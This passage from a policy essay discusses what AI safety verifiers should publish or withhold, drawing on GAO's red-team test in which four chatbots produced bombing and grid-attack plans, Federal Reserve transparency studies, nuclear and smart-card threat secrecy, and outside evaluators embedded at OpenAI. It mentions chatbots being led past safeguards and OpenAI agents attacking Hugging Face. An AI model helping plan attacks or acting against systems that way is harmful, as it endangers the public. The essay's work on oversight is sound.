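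GAO named the four products and explained how it chose them and randomly assigned them, two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. A table shows the results for platforms A to D, including whether each suggested a method, a place and a time, but it replaces the names of targets with terms like "specific hotel". GAO also printed a redacted timeline, an altered image and a simulated map. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes a video in which Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, explained that the agency left out the prompts and the "recipes". GAO also withheld its methods for getting past the safeguards and did not say which letter stood for which company. Its reason, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, was that disclosure could help others reproduce the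 experiments.

Readers could still check quite a lot. GAO printed mistakes in the plans, such as a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. It also printed the companies' letters, including Anthropic's serious objection that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much help the chatbots added. GAO replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the investigation. Yet its summary says the chatbots produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That may well be true, but GAO didn't test it, and readers can see the problem only because GAO published the objection. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. Readers can also use the table to correct an error in the press. FedScoop wrote that two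 chatbots suggested drone attacks, but the table shows one drone attack and one firearms attack.

Some disputes can't be settled from the published version. OpenAI complained that the report doesn't consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added, and only the withheld transcripts could show whether that is true. Withholding can also slow repairs. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Such detail should go to the developer of the faulty product but not to the public.

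GAO's choices mostly hold up when judged by how much more publication would help an attacker. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, GAO says the details were "not novel" and that many are on the internet. An attacker would gain most from the assembled plan and from prompts known to work, and GAO withheld both. I am less convinced by its use of letters in place of product names. All four products failed, so telling an attacker which one wrote which plan would probably add little, and hiding it makes it harder to hold a particular company to account. A better argument for the letters is that readers would have ranked the companies on a single trial each, but GAO could have printed a warning against that.

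Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Walsh as saying there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research at all. GAO could remove the dangerous parts and publish the rest.

### Held-out tests

In 2024 researchers at Scale AI checked how much models gain from having seen a test before. They wrote roughly a thousand new questions to match a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new questions, while the leading models did about as well as on the public ones. So publishing a test doesn't always ruin it, but nobody can tell whether it has without a fresh test.

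The secrecy here protects the measurement. A member of the public can read an ordinary test question without endangering anyone. The questions need to be kept from developers and from anyone who might post them where a developer's software would collect them. In the invented case, two engineers from developers sit on the panel, so if the verifier circulates document 3 to the panel, it reveals the test to developers even if it hides the document from the public. The engineers should see the test's specification and some sample questions, and leave the real ones to others.

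This ground should apply only if the questions are actually secret from developers and the verifier is still using them or intends to reuse them. Some biology questions may also be information hazards, which must stay secret even after the verifier retires the test. The verifier should record the two grounds separately, or it may publish dangerous questions by mistake or keep harmless ones secret forever. While the test is secret, however, outsiders can't check it for wrong answers.

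### Weighing harm against scrutiny

A passage that meets the definition of a ground for secrecy is only a candidate for withholding. The verifier should withhold it only if the expected added harm from publication, H, is greater than the value of outside scrutiny, v. H is the increase in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Losses from embarrassment don't count. The value v includes the mistakes that outsiders would find, the favours that scrutiny would deter insiders from doing, and the trust that people could reasonably place in the result. Both numbers should measure only what publishing the passage adds over publishing the best harmless summary of it.

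Suppose the panel thinks publishing the full threat description would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 in 100,000, and that such an attack would kill 10,000 people. H is then 0.1 expected deaths a year. Suppose outside readers also have a 2 per cent chance of finding a serious gap in the description, and closing it would lower the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000. Leaving aside trust and deterrence, v is then 0.02 expected deaths prevented a year. H is five times as large, so the panel should withhold the document.

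If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding a gap, v rises to 0.2 and the panel should publish the full text. But if a summary would let them find three-quarters of the gaps they would find with the full text, the extra value of the full text falls to 0.05, and the panel should publish only the summary. A good summary often makes it easier to justify keeping the details secret, so a body that refuses to write one has a weaker case for secrecy.

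The table applies these tests to the twelve documents.

| No. | Document | Ground | Who is harmed by printing it | Does the harm fade? | Would a summary serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition of the threshold | None, if the wording is general | Nobody | No harm to fade | Not needed; print in full |
| 2 | Threat description | Information hazard | The public | Hardly | Yes: types of attacker and of help, without laboratory steps |
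| 3 | Test questions | Held-out test; for some questions, also information hazard | Those who rely on the scores; the public | When the test retires, except for dangerous questions | Yes: number, type, marking and harmless samples |
| 4 | Scoring rule | None, except for dangerous model answers | The public, from those answers | Hardly | Only for the answers; print the rule and pass mark |
| 5 | Required safeguards | None, if written as performance standards | Nobody | No harm to fade | Not needed; print in full |
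| 6 | Results for named models | Security-sensitive if a model in use does badly; seldom a trade secret | The public | When the developer fixes or withdraws the model | Partly: scores without names explain the pass mark but hide who failed |
| 7 | Safeguard settings | Security-sensitive; sometimes a trade secret | The public; the developer | When the settings change | Yes: share of test attacks stopped |
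| 8 | Developers' comments | Trade secret or security-sensitive, in passages | The developer; the public | Usually | Yes, for those passages; print the rest |
| 9 | Expert reviews | Information hazard, in passages | The public | Hardly | Yes, for those passages; print the rest |
| 10 | Minutes | That of any secret material they repeat | As for that material | As for that material | Yes, for those passages |
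| 11 | Votes | None | Nobody, on these grounds | No harm to fade | No: a total hides who voted for what |
| 12 | Funding and interests | None | Nobody | No harm to fade | Not needed; print in full |

Only documents 2, 3 and 7 stay mostly closed. If the developers claimed that the scores in document 6 were trade secrets, the claim would fail, but the verifier might still withhold some names until the developers had fixed their models. The director wants minutes and votes kept private to protect frank discussion, which isn't one of the four grounds. It may be a good reason to close a meeting, but it doesn't show that publishing the votes would be dangerous.

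The obvious objection to the rule is that H and v are guesses, and the people who make them usually prefer secrecy. A developer bears the harm from disclosure and gets few of the benefits of scrutiny. The verifier's staff know which embarrassing emails will follow publication, but they can't identify the outsider who would have found the mistake. In the example, changing one guess from 2 to 20 per cent reversed the answer, and nobody on the panel could say which figure was right. Sagar's complaint about letting the executive judge its own secrets seems to apply equally to a panel applying this rule.

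I think the objection is right about the numbers, but the rule is still useful because it requires whoever wants secrecy to make claims that someone else can check. If a biosecurity scientist says that nobody could find a method elsewhere, the verifier can ask another scientist, with no stake in the answer, to spend two days looking for it. If a developer says a rival would profit from a passage, the verifier can ask how. The verifier can also show the public-health charities the list of documents and ask what they would examine, so that someone makes the case for v. The verifier should write down its estimates as ranges before deciding, so that a reviewer can later compare them with what happened.

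Where the ranges overlap, the default should depend on the reason for secrecy. For a trade secret, the verifier should lean towards publication, because the likely loss is money. It should warn the owner first and publish only what the law and its contracts allow. For an information hazard, it should lean towards secrecy, because nobody can take back a published method. This gives developers a reason to call everything an information hazard, but a label is easier to check than a probability. For example, an outsider who knows that a document contains test scores for five models can tell that it isn't a dangerous method.

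## Deciding which meetings to open

Opening the meetings is a separate decision from sorting the documents. The verifier's director wants the panel to talk in private so that members speak freely, and researchers have tested parts of that argument.

For any discussion, the panel can let people watch, meet in private and publish a record later, or meet in private and publish only its decision and reasons. Political scientists call the first two options transparency in process, because outsiders can see the discussion itself, and the third transparency in rationale. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) takes this distinction from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge.

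The large central banks set interest rates in private but have disagreed about what to publish. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve released minutes and transcripts, and the Bank of England released only minutes. The European Central Bank released neither and explained its decisions at a press conference, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2017).

### What an audience does to an argument

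The political theorist Jon Elster compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789, which debated in front of crowded public galleries. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), Elster distinguishes arguing, which means giving reasons that others might accept, from bargaining, which relies on promises and threats. An audience makes open bargaining embarrassing. Someone who wants a rule because it suits his employer has to explain why it is good for everyone, and he may have to change his demand to fit that explanation.

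But an audience also makes it harder to back down. James Madison later said that if the American delegates had taken public positions at the start, they would have felt obliged to keep them. An engineer who has told a public meeting that a pass mark of 40 would ruin her company can't easily vote for 45 a month later. Members also find it easier to make deals in private. The insurer might accept a weaker pass mark in return for stricter safeguards, which could be a sensible compromise or a bad one.

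Simone Chambers's *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) explains why neither closed nor public meetings are reliably better. People reason more carefully when others question them, and they give less selfish reasons when they have to address the whole public. A closed meeting can have plenty of questioning if its members disagree, but they may settle for reasons that only they find convincing. In a public meeting, speakers may stop answering each other and start flattering the audience.

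Who attends a closed meeting therefore matters. On the invented panel, five of the nine members work for the verifier or for developers that pay it, so the insurer, the public-health official and the two biosecurity scientists would have to do most of the questioning.

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) gives a different reason for caution. Experts who want to look competent may say what people expect a competent expert to say. Suppose 60 per cent of models are harmless and half of all experts are good. Good experts judge a model correctly nine times out of ten, and poor ones guess. Good experts then say "harmless" 58 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent, so a listener who hears only the opinion should think slightly better of an expert who says "harmless". An expert who finds signs of danger, and isn't sure how good she is, has a reason to keep quiet. If the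 listener later learns whether the model was dangerous, the expert will look more competent, on average, if she reports what she found.

Prat concludes that publishing the consequences of a decision generally helps the public, while publishing what the expert did can make experts conform. De Fine Licht and Naurin object that political decision-makers can seldom keep the content of their decisions secret. A standards panel likewise has to publish its binding criteria, but it can withhold who said what in an early discussion and later publish how the models that passed its test behaved.

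### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, provides the best evidence on how publication affects experts, because its members learned unexpectedly that their words were on record. The staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had also transcribed and archived nearly everything they had said. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

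The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He said members needed to be able to try out ideas they hadn't fully thought through and drop the ones that failed.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested this by checking whether members became less willing to disagree. Formal votes were nearly always unanimous, so they used records Ellen Meade had made from the 1989 to 1997 transcripts. These contained about 1,200 entries on whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members voiced less dissent after 1993. However, a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, because the economy changed over those years and the Clinton administration appointed more academic economists to the committee.

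Hansen and colleagues used a stronger design. They reasoned that publication should matter more to newcomers, who still have a reputation to make, than to veterans. The economy might explain a change after 1993 that both groups shared, but publication was the more likely cause if newcomers changed more. The researchers followed the 19 people on the committee at the time of the discovery, for up to four years before and after it. They measured what members talked about with a program that sorts words into topics by which words tend to occur together.

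They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, members discussed what to do, usually after Greenspan had made a proposal. The table gives the estimated change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the committee's average before the discovery.

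| Part of the meeting | Measure | Change for newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the economy | Numbers mentioned | +48% |
| Views of the economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| Policy discussion | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy discussion | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy discussion | Numbers mentioned | +78% |
| Policy discussion | Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | +3.5% |

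Newcomers apparently prepared more once they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, and they covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. But in the policy discussion they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were less likely to disagree with the chairman. The economists call the extra preparation "discipline" and the reluctance to stand out "conformity". As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects.

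To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, the economists measured influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counted as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, took up her topics. After 1993, newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 per cent relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. The economists conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because a chairman can take up a colleague's topic without accepting her argument, and the study doesn't show whether interest-rate decisions improved.

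The evidence for conformity is also a little fragile. When Hansen and colleagues applied their stronger design to Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Their estimate of the change in dissent also lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. The fall in newcomers' questions is more worrying for a standards panel, because people who ask fewer questions may miss a flaw in the test.

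The extra preparation was clearest when members delivered prepared views, and the conformity was clearest when they had to react on the spot. A standards panel could therefore hear evidence and prepared statements in public, then hold its first discussion of possible answers in private. This inference rests on a single committee, but it is more useful than a general preference for openness or secrecy.

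A record can also reveal what published reasons leave out. FOMC statements usually sound unanimous, but the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko found in old transcripts that members disagreed about how interest rates affect the economy, not just about the data. The chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). If the verifier's director always got the pass mark he wanted, outsiders would have trouble learning that from a well-written rationale.

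If a panel opens its meetings or publishes their records, members can talk somewhere else instead. After television cameras came into meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers, the commissioner Margot Wallström said participants were gaining weight because they now had longer private lunches beforehand. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe a tradition of settling things orally in Sweden, where the public can see many official documents. A commission investigating Sweden's Cold War cooperation with NATO had to look in London for some of the most important documents because the Stockholm archives didn't have them. A panel that opens every session may have a less complete record than one that closes a few and takes good minutes.

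### Whether people want to watch or to hear reasons

Besides better decisions, a panel may hope that openness will lead people to accept its standard. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, tested this with invented stories about decisions in schools. Their participants, upper secondary students, read about a conference of student representatives, teachers' representatives and the head teacher. It set the rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. Each student read one of five versions and judged how fair the procedure was:

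- The conference met in private and gave no reasons.
- It met in private, and the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- It gave reasons, and students could watch by webcam, but the story included nothing from the discussion.
- It gave reasons, students could watch, and an extract showed the representatives listening to each other and exchanging arguments.
- It gave reasons, students could watch, and an extract showed them making demands and threats.

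Students thought the private conference that gave no reasons was less fair than any other version. They rated the webcam version with a good discussion above both private versions and the version that merely let them watch. The researchers found no significant difference between explaining a private decision, offering a webcam and showing a bargaining session. An earlier version of the article, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), concludes that decision-makers can gain much of the benefit of openness by carefully explaining a private decision afterwards. An open meeting does better only if the audience sees respectful, rational argument, which a panel can't guarantee.

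In an experiment on health care, by contrast, people read newspaper-style articles about a decision to stop public funding of fertility treatment and spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Trust in health institutions was highest among those who read nothing about how the authorities had decided, even compared with those who read a favourable account of a citizens' panel. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people dislike watching someone trade off things they consider sacred, such as life or health, against money.

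De Fine Licht later ran an experiment with 1,032 participants to see whether the effect of openness depends on the subject (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) argues that openness is less effective when a decision trades off human life or well-being. A standard for biological weapons involves such a trade-off, because the panel must decide how much extra risk of an attack is acceptable in return for useful models. An honest public discussion of the pass mark might therefore reduce trust in the verifier.

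That isn't a good reason to hide the discussion, because these experiments measured whether people accept a procedure, not whether they should. If openness reveals that a panel chose its pass mark to suit a developer, a loss of trust is a good outcome. The results do support publishing full reasons after every closed session, since silence was the worst policy in the school experiment.

None of this evidence comes from people writing AI standards. The Fed study compares private meetings whose records would stay secret with private meetings whose records would be released five years later, so it doesn't show how members would behave before a live audience. FOMC members also don't work for AI companies, and an engineer may worry more about her employer's lawyers than about her reputation as an expert. The survey participants read short invented stories and couldn't check whether the decision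 was right. The verifier can't learn from either kind of study which arrangement would produce a better test for dangerous models.

### What the law requires

A US government body has less freedom to choose. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is from outside the federal government. Such a committee must announce its meetings, let the public attend and submit statements, and keep detailed minutes. The agency head can close all or part of a meeting only by giving written reasons based on the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act. These include classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information, personal privacy, and information whose early release would seriously frustrate a planned agency action.

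The list doesn't include frank discussion, so the director's argument alone would not be enough to close a federal advisory meeting. The list also doesn't clearly cover dangerous but unclassified scientific information, which is a problem for a committee on biological risks.

California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act requires state bodies to open all their meetings to everyone, with specified exceptions, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 470* (2025). The Act counts any gathering at which a majority of members discuss the body's business as a meeting, so it would cover a working lunch. Before going into closed session, a body must publicly state what kind of matter it will discuss.

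A private verifier usually falls under neither law, because no government body created its panel and the panel doesn't formally advise one. Even regular government use of the panel may not change this. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the federal Act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee, even though the department routinely asked it to assess possible judges. So a government department could probably require the verifier's standard in its contracts without the panel having to open its meetings.

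The working groups that SB 813 requires are a harder case. Under the enacted text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, California's Government Operations Agency must convene them to help identify standards and must report their findings to the legislature. The law doesn't say whether they must meet in public. Bagley-Keene applies to boards and commissions created by statute, and to advisory committees of three or more people that such bodies set up. One can argue that the working groups qualify because a statute requires them, or that they don't because the statute only tells the agency to consult people and the agency, which is run by a single secretary, isn't a board. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, gave the work to a new commission, to which Bagley-Keene would have applied much more clearly.

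The question is therefore unsettled, but the agency could avoid it by opening the meetings voluntarily. This would put few trade secrets at further risk, because the law requires the groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, who would hear any secret revealed even in a closed meeting.

### An agenda for the invented panel

The panel should decide whether to open or close each agenda item instead of the whole meeting. It should hear evidence and vote in public, and close an item only if the members need to discuss secret material or try out ideas for the first time. For secret material, it also has to decide which members should leave. The following agenda covers two days, with a month between them so that outsiders can respond to what they heard on the first day.

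| Item | Documents | Session | What the panel announces or publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First day** | | | |
| 1. Members declare their interests | 12 | Open | The full declarations |
| 2. Staff present the threshold and safeguards; the public-health charities respond | 1, 5 | Open | A recording |
| 3. Outside reviewers and developers give their views, without protected details | 8, 9 | Open | A recording |
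| 4. Staff present trial scores without names and explain possible pass marks | 4, 6 | Open | A recording and the scores |
| 5. The panel reviews laboratory details in the threat description and expert reviews | 2, 9 | Closed: information hazard | The general subject and any change to the public text |
| 6. The panel reviews the test questions; the two developers' engineers leave | 3 | Closed: held-out test | How many questions it replaced and the general reason |
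| 7. The panel reviews one developer's safeguards and results at a time; engineers from other developers leave | 6, 7, 8 | Closed: security-sensitive detail or trade secret | How the evidence affected the required safeguards |
| 8. The panel discusses possible pass marks and compromises for the first time | 4, 5 | Closed: frank discussion | The options, the arguments for and against each, and any deal |
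| **Second day** | | | |
| 9. Staff present the revised text; outsiders object | 1, 4, 5 | Open | A recording and the written objections |
| 10. Members explain their positions and vote | 11 | Open | Each member's vote and reasons, including dissents |

This agenda gives the director part of what he asked for. Members can think aloud in item 8, and the published summary gives their arguments without their names. The panel should also keep a fuller record of that item for possible later release. A verbatim transcript of items 5 to 7 would be another dangerous document to protect, so the note-taker should record objections and decisions and refer to secret passages by number.

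The votes are published with members' names, which may encourage some members to go along with the majority. This can happen in the EU's Council of Ministers, where de Fine Licht and Naurin say that ministers may vote yes to avoid going home as losers. To reduce this problem, the panel can have each member write down a preferred pass mark and reasons before item 8, then publish those notes without names alongside the summary. If the notes differ widely but the final vote is unanimous, outsiders will know to ask what changed people's minds.

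After each closed item the chair should return to open session and say who was in the room, how long they met, why they closed the doors, and what they decided. For item 6, the announcement might read:

> The panel met in private for 90 minutes to review the test questions, which developers must not see in advance. Seven members attended. The two engineers employed by developers left the room. The panel replaced 31 of the 400 questions, mostly because reviewers disagreed about the correct answers. One member objected to closing the discussion of scoring, and the panel will repeat it in public on the second day.

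## Choosing outsiders who may see the secret material

When the chair of the invented panel announces that seven members have replaced 31 of the 400 test questions, the public still doesn't know whether the other 369 are any good. The seven members do know, but they all helped write the standard. The usual remedy is a cleared reviewer, an outsider who may see secret material but is legally bound not to reveal it. As Sagar objects, the public can't check the reviewer either, so the terms of the appointment matter a great deal. Two older industries have tried versions of this arrangement, and AI developers are now negotiating their own.

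### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants and sets the design basis threat, which is the sort of attack they must be able to fight off. The general rule is public and describes several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The details, such as the weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb, are in orders that the NRC shares only with plant owners. This is the same arrangement as a public threshold with a secret annex.

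The NRC revised the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a congressional subcommittee asked GAO to examine the revision process. GAO's investigators interviewed three of the four commissioners who had been in office and compared the final text with what the NRC's threat analysts had recommended. They then wrote a classified report and a public one, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

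GAO found the process generally logical, but with two problems. The first was that the analysts had collected the industry's comments themselves. After hearing from the industry and others, they decided against including a larger vehicle bomb and removed certain weapons from the draft. The industry had argued that some of these threats were too expensive to defend against, or could only come from an enemy state and so were the government's job. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO did not accuse the analysts of giving in to the industry, but said the process created the appearance that they had. Because there was little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, the analysts had to rely heavily on judgement, which made it hard to tell whether they had been persuaded or had given in.

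The second problem was with the commissioners, who removed two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use and reduced the weight of equipment and explosives each attacker was assumed to carry. They reasoned that a private security force can't reasonably be expected to defend against everything. That is a fair consideration, but they had no written criteria for what was reasonable. NRC officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and GAO wanted the criteria for more or less that reason.

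Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the report showed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. The investigators didn't go that far because, even with the secret files, they couldn't tell whether the industry's arguments had persuaded the analysts or merely worn them down. Cleared reviewers may not be able to learn why something changed, even when they can see what changed and when.

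As a result of the review, the NRC arranged for its analysts to give senior managers an initial assessment before the managers hear from the industry, and for another branch to evaluate the comments first, according to GAO's record of what happened to its recommendations.

Congress had meanwhile passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to revise the threat again and consider 12 factors, including sizable explosive devices, attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant and attacks on shipments of spent fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2008). This time the NRC published a less detailed version for public comment. The campaign group Public Citizen and others challenged the final rule in court, mainly because it didn't require plants to defend themselves against air attacks. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2009, in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

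Everyone knew the rule left out aircraft, so the challengers could argue about that, but they could hardly have sued over the two missing weapons without knowing what they were. Only someone with access to the secret text could question the decision to leave those weapons out, and the people with access were mostly officials and the companies that had to pay for the defences.

Two features of the investigation are worth copying. Congress, not the NRC, chose the investigators. The investigators also read the successive drafts and the final text, so they could publish a table showing, without naming any weapon, that the commissioners had removed some of the weapons the analysts recommended. A reviewer who had seen only the final text would have missed both problems.

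### The smart-card attack catalogue

European certifiers judge smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, using a public guide called *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*. A laboratory attacks the chip and gives each successful attack points for the time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the chip and number of samples it required. More difficult attacks score more points, and a chip can get the highest rating only if every successful attack scores at least 31.

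The catalogue of attacks is a separate document, shared within a closed group of laboratories, chip and card makers, and certification bodies. This lets makers learn of a new attack in time to redesign their chips, and it lets laboratories in different countries try the same attacks. Outsiders can still criticise the scoring, for example by arguing that it gives too many points for expensive equipment that thieves can now rent.

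The closed group can also miss a flaw, even when many qualified people examine the same thing. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from a widely used family of Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. His paper, *EUCLEAK*, notes that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications at the highest level. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since the attack takes expertise and costly equipment, and the laboratories knew more about the chips than Roche did.

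An AI standard could fairly easily copy this division between public and secret material. The rule for scoring an attack on a model's safeguards would be public, and the catalogue of working attacks would go only to those who need it. But the group with access shouldn't have the same makeup as the smart-card group, where almost everyone makes, tests or certifies chips for a living.

### Who picks the reviewers, and who pays them

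So far, AI developers have mostly let outsiders in to examine the developers' own models and claims. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work temporarily inside OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI was under some pressure to do this after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it described the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

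OpenAI picked all four. It also approves the individuals, at least at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that has published its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the company can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds. A developer shouldn't have to admit someone about to join a rival, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that developers worry about this. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But if a developer doesn't have to give a reason for rejecting someone, it can use the screening to keep out its critics.

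The usual way to keep a developer from excluding critics is to have whoever runs the review nominate the reviewers. The developer can object in writing on security or conflict-of-interest grounds, and a third party decides. Requiring a government security clearance doesn't solve the problem, because the government can also refuse to clear a critic.

Transluce's financial terms are as free of conflicts of interest as one could expect from a private agreement. It takes no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. That works for a six-week pilot by a non-profit with other income, but it won't sustain a whole profession of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't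 depend on the company they audit. One simple way is for a public body to collect a fixed levy from every developer and pay the reviewers itself.

Goodfire's work may be very useful, but its role is different enough that it probably shouldn't count as outside review. It will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

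### What they may see

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements give less, as Transluce says in its announcement. Its staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They may also review selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for further access.

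Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Its staff may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but if any other employee approaches them, they must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees "tell you what you’re missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

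Von Arx's objection seems right for reviewers looking for problems the company hasn't noticed, because a reviewer limited to an agreed list of documents will mostly find errors in those documents. Employees who want to help may also be nervous. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* mentions that OpenAI had dismissed several researchers over passing confidential information to METR. If that is true, an approved list of interviewees could at least protect the employees on it, but everyone else would have good reason to keep quiet.

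METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The harsh headline deserves some caution because the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the admission about scope comes from OpenAI itself.

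Outsiders also need time to use their access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outsiders have had with models before release. METR had two weeks with one OpenAI model in November 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with another in April 2026. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and handed much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

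Brundage and colleagues offer a useful scale for all this, with four AI Assurance Levels. Each level leaves the auditor taking less on the company's word:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
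- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

No cleared reviewer today can honestly tell the public that a developer hasn't been deceptive. Reviewers can at most say how much they took on trust.

The same paper suggests ways to protect secrets without excluding outsiders. A few members of the team can read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system can summarise documents that no outsider may read. The first method is well tested in other industries. Greenblatt's experience is a reason to be wary of the second, particularly if the company supplies the AI system.

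Developers usually hold the secret material, but for nuclear weapons the government holds it, and a developer needs the government's help to find out whether its model has learned it. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests on artificial conversations. Outsiders can't do much with that figure because the list of warning signs is secret. But neither side could have done the work alone, and for material this dangerous, a classified review by an agency that answers to elected officials is probably the best available check.

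### What they may publish

The fiercest arguments have been over what evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it doesn't ask to approve the full text and only redacts confidential information.

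Under the rule for new firms, an evaluator gains the right to publish freely once the developer trusts it, so a firm that wants this right has a reason to be agreeable in its first few reports.

Under the November agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the text before publication and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

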